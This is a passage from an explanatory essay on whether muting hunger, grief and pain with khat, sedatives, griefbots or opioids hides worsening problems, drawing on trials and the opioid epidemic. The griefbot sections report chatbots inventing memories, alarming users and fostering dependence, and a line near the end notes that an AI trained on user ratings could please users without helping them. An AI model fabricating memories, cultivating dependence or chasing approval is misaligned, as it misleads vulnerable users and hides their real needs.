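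Appetite suppressants could help people with some eating disorders and harm people with others. In someone who binges, the urge to eat exceeds what the body needs, and Rutigliani and colleagues mention a study in which a GLP-1 drug reduced binge eating more than the comparison treatment did. Someone with anorexia already overrides her hunger, and a drug that weakened it would remove one of the few things still pushing her to eat. The relevant trials are small or missing, and it would be unethical to give the drug to people with anorexia to see what happened. *Miracle and/or Minefield?*, a review of the drugs and eating disorders, explains that appetite depends on several overlapping pathways, so blocking one would not necessarily suppress it completely, though even a partial loss of appetite could be dangerous for a patient who is already starving.

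Body weight is misleading in some of these cases. A woman with a BMI of 32 who has almost stopped eating may get compliments for months, because everyone around her sees her losing weight and assumes the treatment is working.

### Dulling hunger when food is short

Everyone in SELECT had enough to eat, but the slow decline described in the detection objection would occur in people who do not. Some of them already dull their hunger with cheap substances such as tobacco, coca leaves, glue fumes or khat.

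People in Ethiopia and other countries around the Red Sea chew the leaves of khat, a plant that contains the stimulants cathinone and cathine. *Determinants of undernutrition among khat chewing and non-khat chewing male adults*, which compared men in Addis Ababa, lists loss of appetite among the stimulants' supposed effects. It also reports that a third of adult men in Ethiopia are underweight, with a BMI below 18.5. If khat does suppress hunger, it does so in a country where hunger is often a sign that a man needs more food.

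*Khat consumption and undernutrition among adult population in Ethiopia* combined the available studies and found that, in high-risk groups, people who chewed khat were 47% more likely to be undernourished. If this figure is an odds ratio, the measure the review uses elsewhere, the difference is smaller than it sounds. For example, if 33% of people who don't chew khat were undernourished, about 42% of chewers would be.

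Three case-control studies, which the review considers better evidence, also found a link. But studies with large national samples found a weaker link than studies from particular regions. The review suggests that the harm is concentrated in certain places. Alternatively, small studies may be easier to publish when their findings are striking.

Even a firm link between khat and thinness would not prove that muted hunger was the cause. The review notes that chewers may spend money on khat that they would otherwise spend on food. Poverty could also cause both, because a man with no supper may chew khat to get through the evening. In that case he would be thin whether he chewed or not, and the khat would at least make him less miserable. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record what the same people ate, spent and felt on days with and without khat. The existing studies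 mostly compare different people at a single point in time, so they are weak evidence that dulling hunger makes anyone thinner.

Drugs that suppress appetite are better evidence that people can feel less hungry while food is scarce than that this relief hides their need for food. A hungry man may chew khat and still know that he needs to eat.

### What surveys and tape measures would show

Governments and aid agencies monitor hunger mainly by asking people about it and by measuring their bodies. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses the Food Insecurity Experience Scale, which has eight questions, ranging from whether people worried about getting enough food to whether they went a whole day without eating. One asks whether they were hungry but did not eat. A child is classed as stunted if her height is more than two standard deviations below the median for her age in a reference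 population, and as wasted if her weight is that far below the median for her height. Health workers also measure around the upper arm, which gets thinner as a person loses fat and muscle.

Suppose that in a district of 1,000 adults, 100 go short of food in an ordinary year and 300 in a bad one. Nine in ten of those who go short tell a survey that they were hungry and did not eat, unless they have suppressed their hunger. Arm measurements identify eight in ten of those who go short, whether or not they have suppressed their hunger.

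| | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adults short of food | 100 | 300 |
| Report hunger if nobody mutes it | 90 | 270 |
| Report hunger if two-thirds mute it in the bad year only | 90 | 90 |
| Report hunger if two-thirds mute it in both years | 30 | 90 |
| Found by arm measurement | 80 | 240 |

Muting hunger hides a trend only if it spreads while things get worse. If the same share of people had always muted their hunger, the survey's figure would be far too low, but it would still triple when need tripled. If people start muting it because of the shortage, the figure stays the same even though need has tripled. Use of khat or a cheap appetite pill might well spread this way, since people have more reason to use them when food runs out.

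The full scale would do better than this one question, because a person can report that the household ran out of food without feeling hungry. But the scale asks whether each problem happened because of a lack of money or other resources. A man who chewed khat all afternoon and missed supper may honestly say that he didn't want any. He may also worry less about food. Khat would therefore lead him to report fewer problems on some of the eight questions, but not on all of them.

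Body measurements don't depend on what anyone feels, but some change slowly. Arm circumference and weight can change within weeks, whereas a child has to grow poorly for months before her height shows it. If only the adults in a family mute their hunger, a hungry three-year-old will still cry and her parents will hear her, so a shortage would stay hidden from the family only if the children's hunger were muted too.

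Officials might not notice if food surveys and children's body measurements disagreed, because the two often disagree already. *Household food access and child malnutrition* compared them in 800 households across eight countries, using a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Children in households that scored 10 points worse were only about 0.2 standard deviations behind in growth. *Household food insecurity and its association with nutritional status* found that 12.9% of children in food-insecure homes in one Ethiopian district were wasted, compared with 7.6% in secure ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. The difference in the share of children who were underweight, 22.6% against 11.8%, was statistically significant. *The role of household food insecurity in malnutrition among Indonesian children* reports that only one of the Indonesian studies it reviewed found a significant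 link between food insecurity and wasting.

Reported hunger and wasting can disagree for ordinary reasons. Infections make children thin even when there is food in the house, and a mother who runs short may go without so that her children can eat. So if reported hunger were low and wasting high, officials could reasonably blame diarrhoea and might not consider muted hunger.

It would be more informative to follow both measures in the same places for years and see whether they diverge. *Ethiopia National Food and Nutrition Survey* describes a planned national study that uses the FAO's questions and also measures people's height, weight and arms. If the study were repeated, and reported hunger stayed level while arms got thinner, that would be a reason to ask whether people were chewing something that suppresses appetite. Other signs might reveal a shortage sooner, such as rising food prices,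 the unrest they can cause, or the newspaper reports that Sen thought help to prevent famines. Unrest is a less reliable sign than prices, which can be checked in any market, because it depends partly on people feeling hungry.

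## Drugs and chatbots that ease grief

Unlike hunger or a toothache, grief follows a loss that nobody can repair, but the rest of the mourner's life can get worse unnoticed. A widow who feels better because of a pill or a chatbot may still lose touch with her friends, never learn to manage the money her husband handled, or develop a disorder that a doctor could have treated.

One such disorder is prolonged grief disorder. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a diagnosis requires symptoms lasting at least six months under the International Classification of Diseases, or twelve under the American psychiatric manual. The symptoms must cause serious distress or disrupt daily life, and must exceed what is normal for the person's culture and religion. Researchers have also studied much the same condition as "complicated grief". *Optimizing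 Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear, Reynolds and colleagues, 2016) lists its core symptoms as yearning and sorrow, preoccupying thoughts of the dead person, and difficulty accepting the death. The paper reports that it affects about 7% of bereaved people and is associated with higher risks of suicide, cancer and heart disease.

Prolonged grief disorder consists largely of feelings, whereas tooth decay exists whether or not the tooth hurts. A drug that permanently ended a widow's yearning would cure much of her disorder, so muting grief can hide a worsening condition in fewer ways than muting pain can. It could still do so, for example, if the relief were temporary and kept her from adjusting, so that the grief came back when she stopped taking the drug. Her grief could also fade while a separate problem, such as isolation, continued.

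Hatherley and colleagues describe the well-known dual-process model, in which mourners do best when they alternate between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives. Getting stuck on either one raises the risk of prolonged grief. If that is right, relief could help a woman who cries all day and can't get to the bank, but it could harm a man who already avoids every reminder of his late wife. It is unclear from the model which effect is more common.

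### Sedatives after a death

In 2000, British prescribing guidance advised doctors not to give bereaved people benzodiazepines, the group of sedatives that includes diazepam (Valium), and suggested that the drugs might inhibit grieving. Warner, Metcalfe and King knew of no controlled trial supporting this advice, so they ran one and reported it in *Evaluating the use of benzodiazepines following recent bereavement* (2001).

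Researchers recruited people in London whose partner had died within the previous two weeks. Each participant got 20 tablets of either 2 mg diazepam or a placebo and could take up to three a day over six weeks. The researchers measured grief with a questionnaire scored out of 66. The groups differed by only 0.3 points, in favour of placebo, when scores were averaged over the two later assessments, about eight weeks and six to seven months after the death. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6.2 points in favour of diazepam to 6.7 in favour of placebo.

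This counts against a large effect on grief, but the trial was tiny. Warner and colleagues wanted 100 people in each group but analysed only 14 on diazepam and 16 on placebo. If 7% of bereaved people develop complicated grief, we would expect about one case among the 14. A trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate, to 14%.

Diazepam may also have relieved too little distress for the trial to show whether relief gets in the way of mourning. Half of the participants took six tablets or fewer in six weeks, and those given the drug found it no better than placebo at reducing their distress.

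The belief that sedatives delay mourning also made that belief harder to test. All the partners in one local medical practice refused to let their patients take part, and some families objected even when the bereaved person was willing. Another 40 people filled in the questionnaires but would not take tablets. Of the 38 who gave an opinion, 29 agreed that tablets may help someone cope but delay coming to terms with the loss, and none disagreed.

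The clearest hint of harm concerned sleep. By week eight, 9 of the 14 people on diazepam had worse or persisting trouble falling asleep, compared with 4 of the 16 on placebo. Four people on diazepam and none on placebo had worse or persisting bad dreams. But these were two of four questions about sleep, overall sleep quality did not clearly differ, and by month seven the differences had mostly gone. *Initiation of Psychotropic Medication after Partner Bereavement* (Shah, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites the trial as having found "prolonged sleep disturbance", which is a stronger claim than the trial's results justify.

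Shah and colleagues measured how often doctors prescribe these drugs anyway. They used British general practice records to follow 21,122 people aged 60 or over whose partner had died and who had taken no psychiatric drugs in the previous year. The comparison group was 59,280 people of similar age at the same practices who had not lost a partner.

| | Bereaved | Not bereaved |
|---|---:|---:|
| New sedative or anti-anxiety drug within two months | 8.3% | 0.6% |
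| New antidepressant within two months | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Any new psychiatric drug within a year | 17.9% | 5.4% |
| Of those who started a sedative or anti-anxiety drug within two months, share still getting one a year after the death (or matching date) | 13.3% | 14.4% |

Together, the first and last rows imply that about 1% of these older people began long-term use of a sedative or anti-anxiety drug soon after their partner died. That share is small, but widowhood is common, so it amounts to many people. Bereavement leads many more people to start these drugs, but it doesn't seem to make them harder to give up.

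The records contain no measure of grief, so they can't show whether the people who took sedatives adjusted more slowly. But researchers could study this without randomly assigning bereaved people to take sedatives, by comparing medical practices. Doctors' habits had more influence on who got these drugs than age, poverty or other illness did. In the practices that prescribed them least to other patients, 6.2% of newly bereaved people started one within two months, compared with 11.2% in the practices that prescribed them most. If sedatives block mourning, prolonged grief should be somewhat more common among bereaved patients at the high-prescribing practices. The difference would be hard to detect, because only about five more people in every hundred got the drug, and the practices may also differ in other ways.

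### An antidepressant and grief therapy

Shear and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 395 people who had complicated grief. Half had been bereaved for more than 2.3 years. Two-thirds also had major depression, and more than half had wished to be dead at some point since the loss. The researchers randomly assigned them to the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo, and gave half of each group 16 sessions of a therapy for complicated grief.

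The therapy does roughly the opposite of muting. Patients revisit painful memories in their imagination, go back to situations they have been avoiding and, towards the end, hold an imaginary conversation with the dead person. They also work on goals for the future. After 20 weeks, assessors who didn't know which treatment people had received judged how many were much or very much improved:

| Treatment | Much or very much improved |
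|---|---:|
| Placebo | 54.8% |
| Citalopram | 69.3% |
| Placebo and grief therapy | 82.5% |
| Citalopram and grief therapy | 83.7% |

Therapy clearly helped, and thoughts of suicide also declined much more among people who had it. The result for citalopram alone is less clear. *Two Cases of Persistent Complex Bereavement Disorder*, a later case report, describes the drug as no more effective than placebo, but the trial could not rule out a useful benefit. The response rate with citalopram could have been anywhere from slightly lower than with placebo to about two-thirds higher. When planning the trial, Shear and colleagues had assumed that only 20% of people would improve on placebo. More than half did, perhaps because everyone also met regularly with a sympathetic clinician who taught them about grief and encouraged them to resume normal activities.

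The last two rows are the best evidence here on whether a drug can block mourning. If citalopram had dulled people's feelings so much that they could not work through the death, the therapy should have helped them less. The therapy helped them about as much, and the confidence interval makes a response rate below roughly 73% unlikely. But citalopram isn't a sedative, and these people had been grieving for years, so the result provides little evidence about taking diazepam in the week of the funeral.

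Adding citalopram to therapy reduced patients' symptoms of depression a little further. The case report raises the possibility that the modest benefits of antidepressants in earlier grief studies also came from treating depression. A widower on citalopram might therefore feel less low but yearn for his wife as much as before. He would still notice his grief, but a doctor who checked only his depression score might conclude that he had recovered.

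### Opioids, paracetamol and social pain

A drug taken for a bad back could also affect grief if the brain handles physical pain and the pain of separation in partly the same way. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found that low doses of opioids made young animals cry less when separated from their mothers or companions. The psychologist Nathan DeWall and his colleagues later reported that paracetamol, a far milder painkiller, reduced people's hurt feelings.

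Attempts to confirm the paracetamol effect have had mixed results, so it may be small or may not exist. Hurt feelings after a snub are also very different from grief. The opioid finding is more relevant to a slow decline across a whole society, because a drug that dulled the pain of both injury and isolation would remove two warnings at once. But a puppy's cry may be a poor model for grief, because the puppy's mother can respond to it, whereas a widow continues to grieve even when she knows that nobody will respond.

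Gang, Kocsis and colleagues (2021) drew nearly the opposite conclusion about treatment. In *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder*, they propose that prolonged grief involves the brain's reward pathway and resembles an addiction to the person who died. They therefore planned to treat it with naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors and which doctors already use to treat addiction. Given Panksepp's findings, blocking opioids might make separation feel worse.

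No trial has settled whether naltrexone helps people with prolonged grief disorder. The registry entry *Naltrexone Treatment for Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)* records that the Cornell trial enrolled nine people and stopped because too few joined. A second trial, at Texas Tech University, also ended early, with seven patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder (NPGD)*.

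### How people build and use griefbots

A griefbot is a chatbot or avatar that imitates a particular dead person. Some companies sell them openly, and developers can train one on the person's messages, emails, diaries and voice recordings. Many users take the simpler approach of using a general-purpose chatbot. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month, and 17 of them had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot.

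These users told the bot who it was supposed to be. One woman wrote out the history of her relationship with her boyfriend, and a man supplied his friend's favourite phrases. Some added the person's voice from old recordings. They corrected the bot when it got things wrong. One woman told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Another user excused his bot's memory lapses because his uncle had been old and forgetful.

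Most of the users said the bot brought relief, and one compared her bot to a crutch. Another had tried to talk to a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend told her that what was done was done. The bot was available at any hour, and users did not have to worry about wearing it out. A woman who felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother would be better off dead talked to the bot's imitation of her and felt forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real.

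Many of them also worried about becoming dependent on the bot and tried to limit how involved they became. One man feared he would come to treat it as his friend and then be hurt a second time. The bot's mistakes helped users keep their distance, because a reply that contradicted a real memory reminded them that they were talking to a bot. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, so users may have to rely more on their own resolve.

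A convincing bot can also interfere with memory. When one woman showed her bot an old photograph, it said the day had been windy and she had refused to wear her scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had made it up. Another user said she was gradually forgetting how stern her father was, because she didn't want him to be like that. She may be happier for it, and people idealised the dead long before chatbots. But a mourner often can't check an invented memory, because the only other person who was there is usually the one who died.

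Li and Lan interviewed people they found discussing digital mourning on social media, but did not measure their grief. This method would have missed many bad experiences, partly because anyone who tried a bot for a week and hated it did not qualify. The interviews show what griefbots can do for some people, but not how often they help or harm.

The interviews suggest that griefbots could hide more grief than sedatives do. A sedative normally requires a prescription, so a doctor sees the widow at least once and someone like Shah can count the pills later, whereas a griefbot user can grieve in complete privacy. That may be a clear gain for the woman whose friend brushed her off. But if a user has a sister who would have visited had she known, privacy keeps the sister from finding out, just as a companion chatbot that keeps a care-home resident cheerful can hide the resident's loneliness.

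### Griefbots in therapy

Hatherley and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists in Copenhagen, think griefbots could be useful if a therapist supervised them. They start from an established exercise in which the patient talks to an empty chair as though the dead person were sitting in it, then changes places and answers as that person. The imaginary conversation in Shear's therapy is similar. A griefbot could make the exercise more vivid, and a therapist could introduce it gradually, after the patient had written a letter to the dead person and tried the empty chair. The patient could later use it less and less as a way of saying goodbye.

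They also think that making the bot could help by itself, as drawing the dead person or filling a memory box does in art therapy. A son making a bot of his father would have to decide which of his father's jokes to include and whether to give the bot his father's temper. Current services mostly offer a menu of ready-made traits, which leaves the user little to decide.

The main objection to griefbots is that they could help people avoid their grief. Hatherley and colleagues reply that antidepressants and anti-anxiety drugs also alter natural emotions, and that doctors accept them because they work. That comparison is weaker for grief than they suggest, because diazepam did no better than placebo in Warner's trial and citalopram had no clear effect on complicated grief. The treatment with good evidence behind it made people face the loss.

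A more vivid exercise is not obviously a better one. A patient talking to an empty chair has to work out what her mother would have said, and that effort may be what helps. A griefbot does this for her, and it may say something terrible. Christi Angel, an American and a practising Christian, used a bot of her dead partner, and it told her that he was in hell. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such surprises could either help or destabilise a patient. Some therapists have instead tried having a clinician speak while software gives them the dead person's face. The clinician then controls what the patient hears, but the patient has no part in creating the character.

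Other critics fear that companies will encourage dependence because they earn more when people keep talking to their bots. The risk would be greater if Gang and colleagues are right that prolonged grief resembles an addiction, since a bot that answered every night could keep the craving going. Hatherley and colleagues think regulation could deal with this, as it does for addictive medicines. They concede that it would be hard to regulate products such as Replika, whose makers sell it as a companion but which people also use to imitate the dead. Ordinary chatbots like Doubao would be even harder to regulate.

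People also disagree about whether anyone may imitate a dead person who never agreed to it. That matters ethically, but it doesn't affect whether the bot hides a mourner's problems.

Hatherley and colleagues' strongest reply to most of these worries is that a therapist can choose suitable patients, watch how they react and stop if things go badly. The therapist then acts as a substitute monitor. But nearly everyone who uses a griefbot now does so without a therapist, so a good case for supervised use would not show that ordinary use is safe. Hatherley and colleagues themselves say griefbots are not ready for clinics.

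They also write that nobody has yet tested whether griefbots help or harm bereaved patients, so as of 2026 there appears to be no controlled trial of a griefbot that measured grief. A good trial would compare a griefbot with no chatbot and with an ordinary chatbot that doesn't imitate anyone, to see whether the imitation itself makes a difference. It would also record how often people saw friends and family, because a widow who talks to an imitation of her husband every evening might score better on a grief questionnaire while seeing fewer people. And the researchers should take the bot away for a month before the final assessment. If she has adjusted to the death, she should manage without it, but if the bot has only been muting her grief, much of the grief will probably return.

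## What the opioid epidemic shows about muted pain and delayed detection

The morphine trials followed patients in hospital while a doctor looked for the cause of their pain. From the late 1990s, American doctors prescribed similar drugs to people with bad backs and sore knees, who took them at home for months or years. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports almost 500,000 deaths from opioid overdoses since 1999. Official estimates for 2023 to 2025 add more than 180,000.

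Most people who died in the opioid epidemic died from the drug's own effects, usually slowed breathing, rather than from an injury it had hidden. Rising carbon dioxide in the blood normally makes a person feel short of air and breathe harder. Opioids weaken both the feeling and the reflex, so someone can stop breathing without feeling suffocated.

### A fifth vital sign and a new pill

Doctors and nurses routinely record four vital signs: temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. In 1996 the American Pain Society campaigned for them to record pain as a fifth. *Pills and the damage done* recounts how the health system for US veterans then made pain screening compulsory and began asking patients how satisfied they were with their pain care. In 2001 the main body that accredits American hospitals began requiring doctors to assess pain.

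The campaigners had good reason to complain, since doctors had often let people suffer, as Cope's rule about morphine shows. But a pain score falls whenever a drug relieves pain, whether or not the cause has gone. Paracetamol likewise lowers a fever, but few doctors would take a lower temperature as proof that an infection had cleared.

Specialists also became more willing to prescribe opioids for long periods. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* describes a 1996 statement in which two professional societies argued that opioids should have a role, even as a first choice, in treating chronic pain not caused by cancer. Many states then removed penalties for prescribing opioids long-term and in high doses.

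Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in January 1996. The pill releases oxycodone, a drug similar to morphine, over 12 hours, so a patient can sleep through the night. Crushing it releases most of the dose at once. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports that when OxyContin went on sale, crushing a tablet was already known to extract 68% of the drug. Yet the original label, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, included the claim that slow absorption was "believed to reduce the abuse liability".

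Purdue aimed its marketing at family doctors, who had rarely prescribed strong opioids for ordinary chronic pain. It claimed in its sales materials that fewer than 1% of users became addicted, relying heavily on a 100-word letter to a medical journal. *Harmful Marketing* reports that Purdue increased its sales force from 318 to 671 and the number of doctors it targeted from 33,000 to 94,000. Sales representatives earned an average of $55,000 a year, plus bonuses of up to $240,000. More than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses attended Purdue's conferences on pain, according to *Health(care) in the Crisis*, and new patients could get coupons for the drug.

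OxyContin's revenue rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000 and $3.1 billion in 2010. After more than a decade, Purdue admitted that it had no data to show how often patients became addicted, as Egilman, Collins and colleagues recount in *The marketing of OxyContin* (2019).

Several satisfied patients praised OxyContin in a Purdue promotional video, and journalists later investigated what had happened to them. CASW's *What Happened to the Poster Children of OxyContin?* describes one of them, Johnny Sullivan, who fell asleep while driving in 2008 and died at 52. A single crash can't show that the drug was to blame. But while the patients may have described their relief honestly, the video could not have shown how they would be doing ten years later.

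### Heroin, fentanyl and the recent fall

Opioid overdoses killed 8,050 people in 1999, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*. Prescription drugs drove the early rise in these deaths. In 2003, overdoses of all drugs killed 8.9 people per 100,000 (Garnett and Miniño, 2024, *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2003–2023*).

In 2010 Purdue replaced the original OxyContin pill with one that was harder to crush. Many people who had been misusing it switched to heroin, particularly in places where misuse had been common. Deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, began rising in 2013 and later exceeded deaths from either prescription opioids or heroin. The overdose death rate rose from 14.7 per 100,000 in 2014 to a peak of 32.6 in 2022.

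The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, has since recorded a steep fall in overdose deaths. The recent figures below are provisional and come from CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease Almost 27% in 2024* (2025) and *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Stage of the epidemic | Deaths involving opioids |
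|---|---|---:|
| 1999 | Prescription opioids spreading | 8,050 |
| 2017 | Fentanyl spreading | 47,600 |
| 2023 | Just after the peak | 83,140 |
| 2024 | Steep fall | 55,296 |
| 2025 | Slower fall | 44,564 |

Overdoses of all drugs killed an estimated 69,973 people in 2025. CDC (2026) estimated 67,798 deaths in the 12 months to March 2026, 12.3% fewer than in the year before. Opioids still killed more than five times as many people in 2025 as in 1999.

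Few of these deaths now involve the kind of drug that started the epidemic. CDC's *Drug Overdoses* lists 7,989 deaths in 2024 involving the group of opioids that includes morphine and oxycodone, about a tenth of all overdose deaths that year. Some of those people had probably also taken fentanyl.

People disagree about why deaths are falling. The White House credits border security and attacks on drug gangs under President Trump, but WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026) points out that most of the fall came before he returned to office. Researchers give more credit to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and to wider access to treatment. Chinese controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl may also have helped. CBS News' *Overdose deaths fall for 3rd straight year amid a changing drug supply* mentions the possibility that deaths are falling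 partly because so many users have already died, leaving fewer people to overdose.

### How an opioid can worsen pain

The body adapts to regular opioid use. Tolerance means that a patient needs a higher dose to get the same relief. Dependence means that stopping the drug causes withdrawal, with aches, sweating, diarrhoea and anxiety. A patient can be dependent without being addicted, since addiction also involves craving the drug and using it compulsively despite the harm it does.

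Opioids can also cause hyperalgesia, in which the drug makes the nervous system more sensitive to pain. A larger dose should help someone who has become tolerant but may worsen the pain of someone with hyperalgesia. In rats given repeated opioids, for example, pain after surgery lasted longer. The best evidence in people comes from surgery with high doses of short-acting opioids and from experiments in which methadone patients tended to pull their hands out of ice water sooner than other people did. It is much less clear how often hyperalgesia affects ordinary patients with chronic pain, because tolerance and a worsening injury also make them report more pain.

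These adaptations make it hard for patients to judge whether the drug is still helping. Suppose a woman rates her back pain at 6 out of 10, and an opioid at first lowers it to 3. A year later, tolerance and greater sensitivity have brought it back to 6. When she misses a dose, it rises to 8, partly because of withdrawal. She can truthfully tell her doctor that the drug lowers her pain by two points, yet her pain is no lower than before she started. To find this out, she would have to stop taking the drug long enough for the adaptations to fade, or compare herself with similar people who had never taken it.

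In the SPACE trial, reported in 2018, Erin Krebs and colleagues randomly assigned American veterans with chronic back, hip or knee pain to opioids or other painkillers, and adjusted the drugs over a year to suit each patient. The opioid group functioned no better in daily life than the other group, reported slightly worse pain and had more side effects. Patients knew which drugs they were taking, but any bias from this more likely favored the opioids, since people tend to expect a strong drug to work better.

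SPACE does not prove that hyperalgesia caused the difference in pain. The difference was small, and the other painkillers may just have worked a little better. The trial also excluded people already taking opioids long-term, so its results don't show what would happen if such a patient stopped.

The OPAL trial (2023) tested opioids at an earlier stage, in Australians with recent back or neck pain. Everyone received standard advice. Half also took oxycodone for up to six weeks, combined with naloxone to reduce constipation, and the other half took a placebo. The opioid did not clearly reduce pain by the sixth week. A year later, the people who had taken it reported slightly more pain and were at greater risk of misusing opioids. Many participants dropped out or left questionnaires unanswered, which makes the later results less certain. The findings do not apply to pain after surgery or from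 a broken leg, for which opioids often work well.

These trials weaken the comparison with a toothache that vanishes after a pill. Many people on long-term opioids knew they were still in pain, but they could not easily tell that another treatment, or none, would have left them just as well off.

### Did satisfaction scores drive prescribing?

If patients believe a drug is still helping them when it isn't, a hospital that aims to please them may keep prescribing it. American hospitals had a financial reason to please patients from 2012, when Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, tied a small part of their payments to a patient survey. Patients reported how often staff had controlled their pain well and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it.

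Many doctors complained that including questions about pain in Medicare's payment formula rewarded them for handing out opioids. Medicare's managers removed the questions from the formula a few years later, although they said they knew of no study linking the questions to prescribing. They then replaced the questions with ones about how well staff had talked to patients about pain, and from 2019 removed those too.

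The payment rule didn't start the epidemic, because opioid sales quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, before any hospital could lose money over its scores. Earlier satisfaction surveys, such as the veterans' one, may have encouraged prescribing even though no payments depended on them, but that is harder to test.

The best-known evidence against using patient satisfaction as a target is a 2012 study by Joshua Fenton and co-authors. Using a large national survey of adults and later death records, they found that the patients most satisfied with their doctors spent more on health care, were more likely to enter hospital and had a higher death rate. This might be because some doctors always agree to a scan or a prescription. It might also be because seriously ill patients were grateful for frequent care, although the researchers adjusted for the health problems they knew about. The survey asked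 about aspects of care such as listening and explaining, not pain relief. Some studies of hospital patients have found lower death rates where satisfaction was higher.

More direct studies have found little sign that prescribing more opioids leads to better scores. In Michigan, researchers compared how much opioid medicine hospitals prescribed after surgery with how their patients rated their pain care, and the two were unrelated. This is good news for surgeons who want to prescribe less, but the survey may still have influenced prescribing, because doctors could have prescribed more in the mistaken belief that patients would otherwise mark them down. To measure that influence, researchers would need to compare the same doctors' prescribing before and after their pay depended on the scores.

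Patient surveys were therefore probably a minor cause of the epidemic. The better argument against using them as a target is that the woman with back pain would rate her doctor highly for a drug that wasn't helping her. The same problem could arise for an AI system trained on its users' ratings.

### Despair or supply

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had been rising after decades of decline. They later called the suicides, alcohol-related deaths and overdoses behind this rise "deaths of despair", and linked them to worsening work, family and community life.

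If they are right, people's lives got worse and some dulled the distress with a drug, which looks rather like the slow decline in the detection objection. If the main cause was instead a company selling a dangerous pill, many of the same people might have lived reasonably well without it.

Alpert and colleagues tested the second explanation using differences in state prescribing rules. When OxyContin went on sale, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to write each prescription for a strong opioid on a triplicate form. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept a copy, and the third went to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. In 1995, researchers running focus groups for Purdue found so little interest among doctors subject to the rule that they advised the company to promote the drug only in other states.

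In the years after the launch, distribution of OxyContin was more than 50% lower in the triplicate states. The economists then compared how overdose deaths changed in the two groups:

effect = (change in the other states) − (change in the triplicate states)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deaths per 100,000 rose from 4 to 12 in the other states and from 5 to 8 in the triplicate states. The increases are 8 and 3, so the estimated effect would be 5 extra deaths per 100,000. The method assumes that deaths would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the drug had been equally hard to sell everywhere. Similar trends in the two groups before 1996 make this assumption more plausible.

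The triplicate states started with higher death rates but soon had lower ones, and the gap widened for twenty years. Alpert and colleagues estimate that triplicate rules at the launch would have reduced overdose deaths in the other states by 34% between 1996 and 2017, and deaths involving opioids by 45%.

Only five states had triplicate programs, and something else about them could have protected their residents. Indiana and Michigan make that less likely. Both dropped their triplicate forms two years before OxyContin arrived, and their overdose deaths rose about as fast as in states that had never used the forms. The economists also assigned triplicate status to other states at random and rarely got a difference as large. They found no similar gap in other deaths of despair, although one would expect such a gap if the five states had simply been happier places.

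This is strong evidence that supply mattered a great deal. It doesn't refute Case and Deaton, because the estimated effect accounts for less than half of the opioid deaths. Despair may also help explain which patients went on to misuse a drug that millions took. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* reports that 57 million Americans, 17.4% of the population, received an opioid prescription in 2017.

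Case and Deaton's 2015 paper also found that middle-aged white Americans were reporting more pain, worse health and more mental distress during years when doctors were prescribing far more opioids. The drugs evidently did not mute pain enough to keep it from showing up in surveys.

### Who noticed, and when

It took a quarter of a century before anyone could separate the effect of OxyContin from other factors, though other people had noticed parts of the problem much sooner.

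| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Doctors and journalists | People were misusing OxyContin | Patients and local reports |
| 2001 | West Virginia and Florida officials | Purdue's marketing might be misleading | Company documents |
| 2003 | Drug Enforcement Administration | The marketing had made abuse much worse | Evidence of abuse and marketing |
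| 2007 | Federal prosecutors | Purdue had misled people about addiction | Company documents |
| 2015 | Case and Deaton | Death rates in middle age were rising | Death certificates and health surveys |
| 2017 | Federal government | Opioids had become a public health emergency | National death counts |
| 2021 | Alpert and colleagues | OxyContin's launch explained a large share of deaths | Death records, drug shipments and unsealed court files |

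The first warning came after about four years, which is quick for a new drug. Art Van Zee, a doctor in rural Virginia, was one of the people who raised the alarm, and he describes the affair in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009). Doctors like him could see what was happening to their patients without a national database.

The response was far slower. West Virginia sued Purdue in June 2001, and Florida opened an investigation that November, then closed it about a year later after a $2 million settlement. In 2007 the company and its executives paid more than $600 million in fines and other payments. But OxyContin's annual revenue almost tripled between 2000 and 2010. The table is therefore better evidence that people can notice a harm and fail to stop it than that muted pain hid the harm. Companies' lobbying to protect their profits, which Clarke describes, would explain much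 of this delay even if muted pain played no part.

Pain relief may still have made the warnings easier to dismiss, since a drug that hurt everyone who took it would have had fewer defenders. Purdue could point to grateful patients, and its lawyers could blame the deaths on criminals and careless doctors.

Death counts eventually made the scale of the harm hard to deny, but they are an imperfect way to monitor it. A death certificate that lists an overdose without naming the drug doesn't show whether OxyContin or fentanyl was involved. CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026) reports that the share of overdose deaths with a named drug rose from 81% in 2014 to 96% in 2024. That improvement alone could make deaths from a particular drug appear to rise by about 19%.

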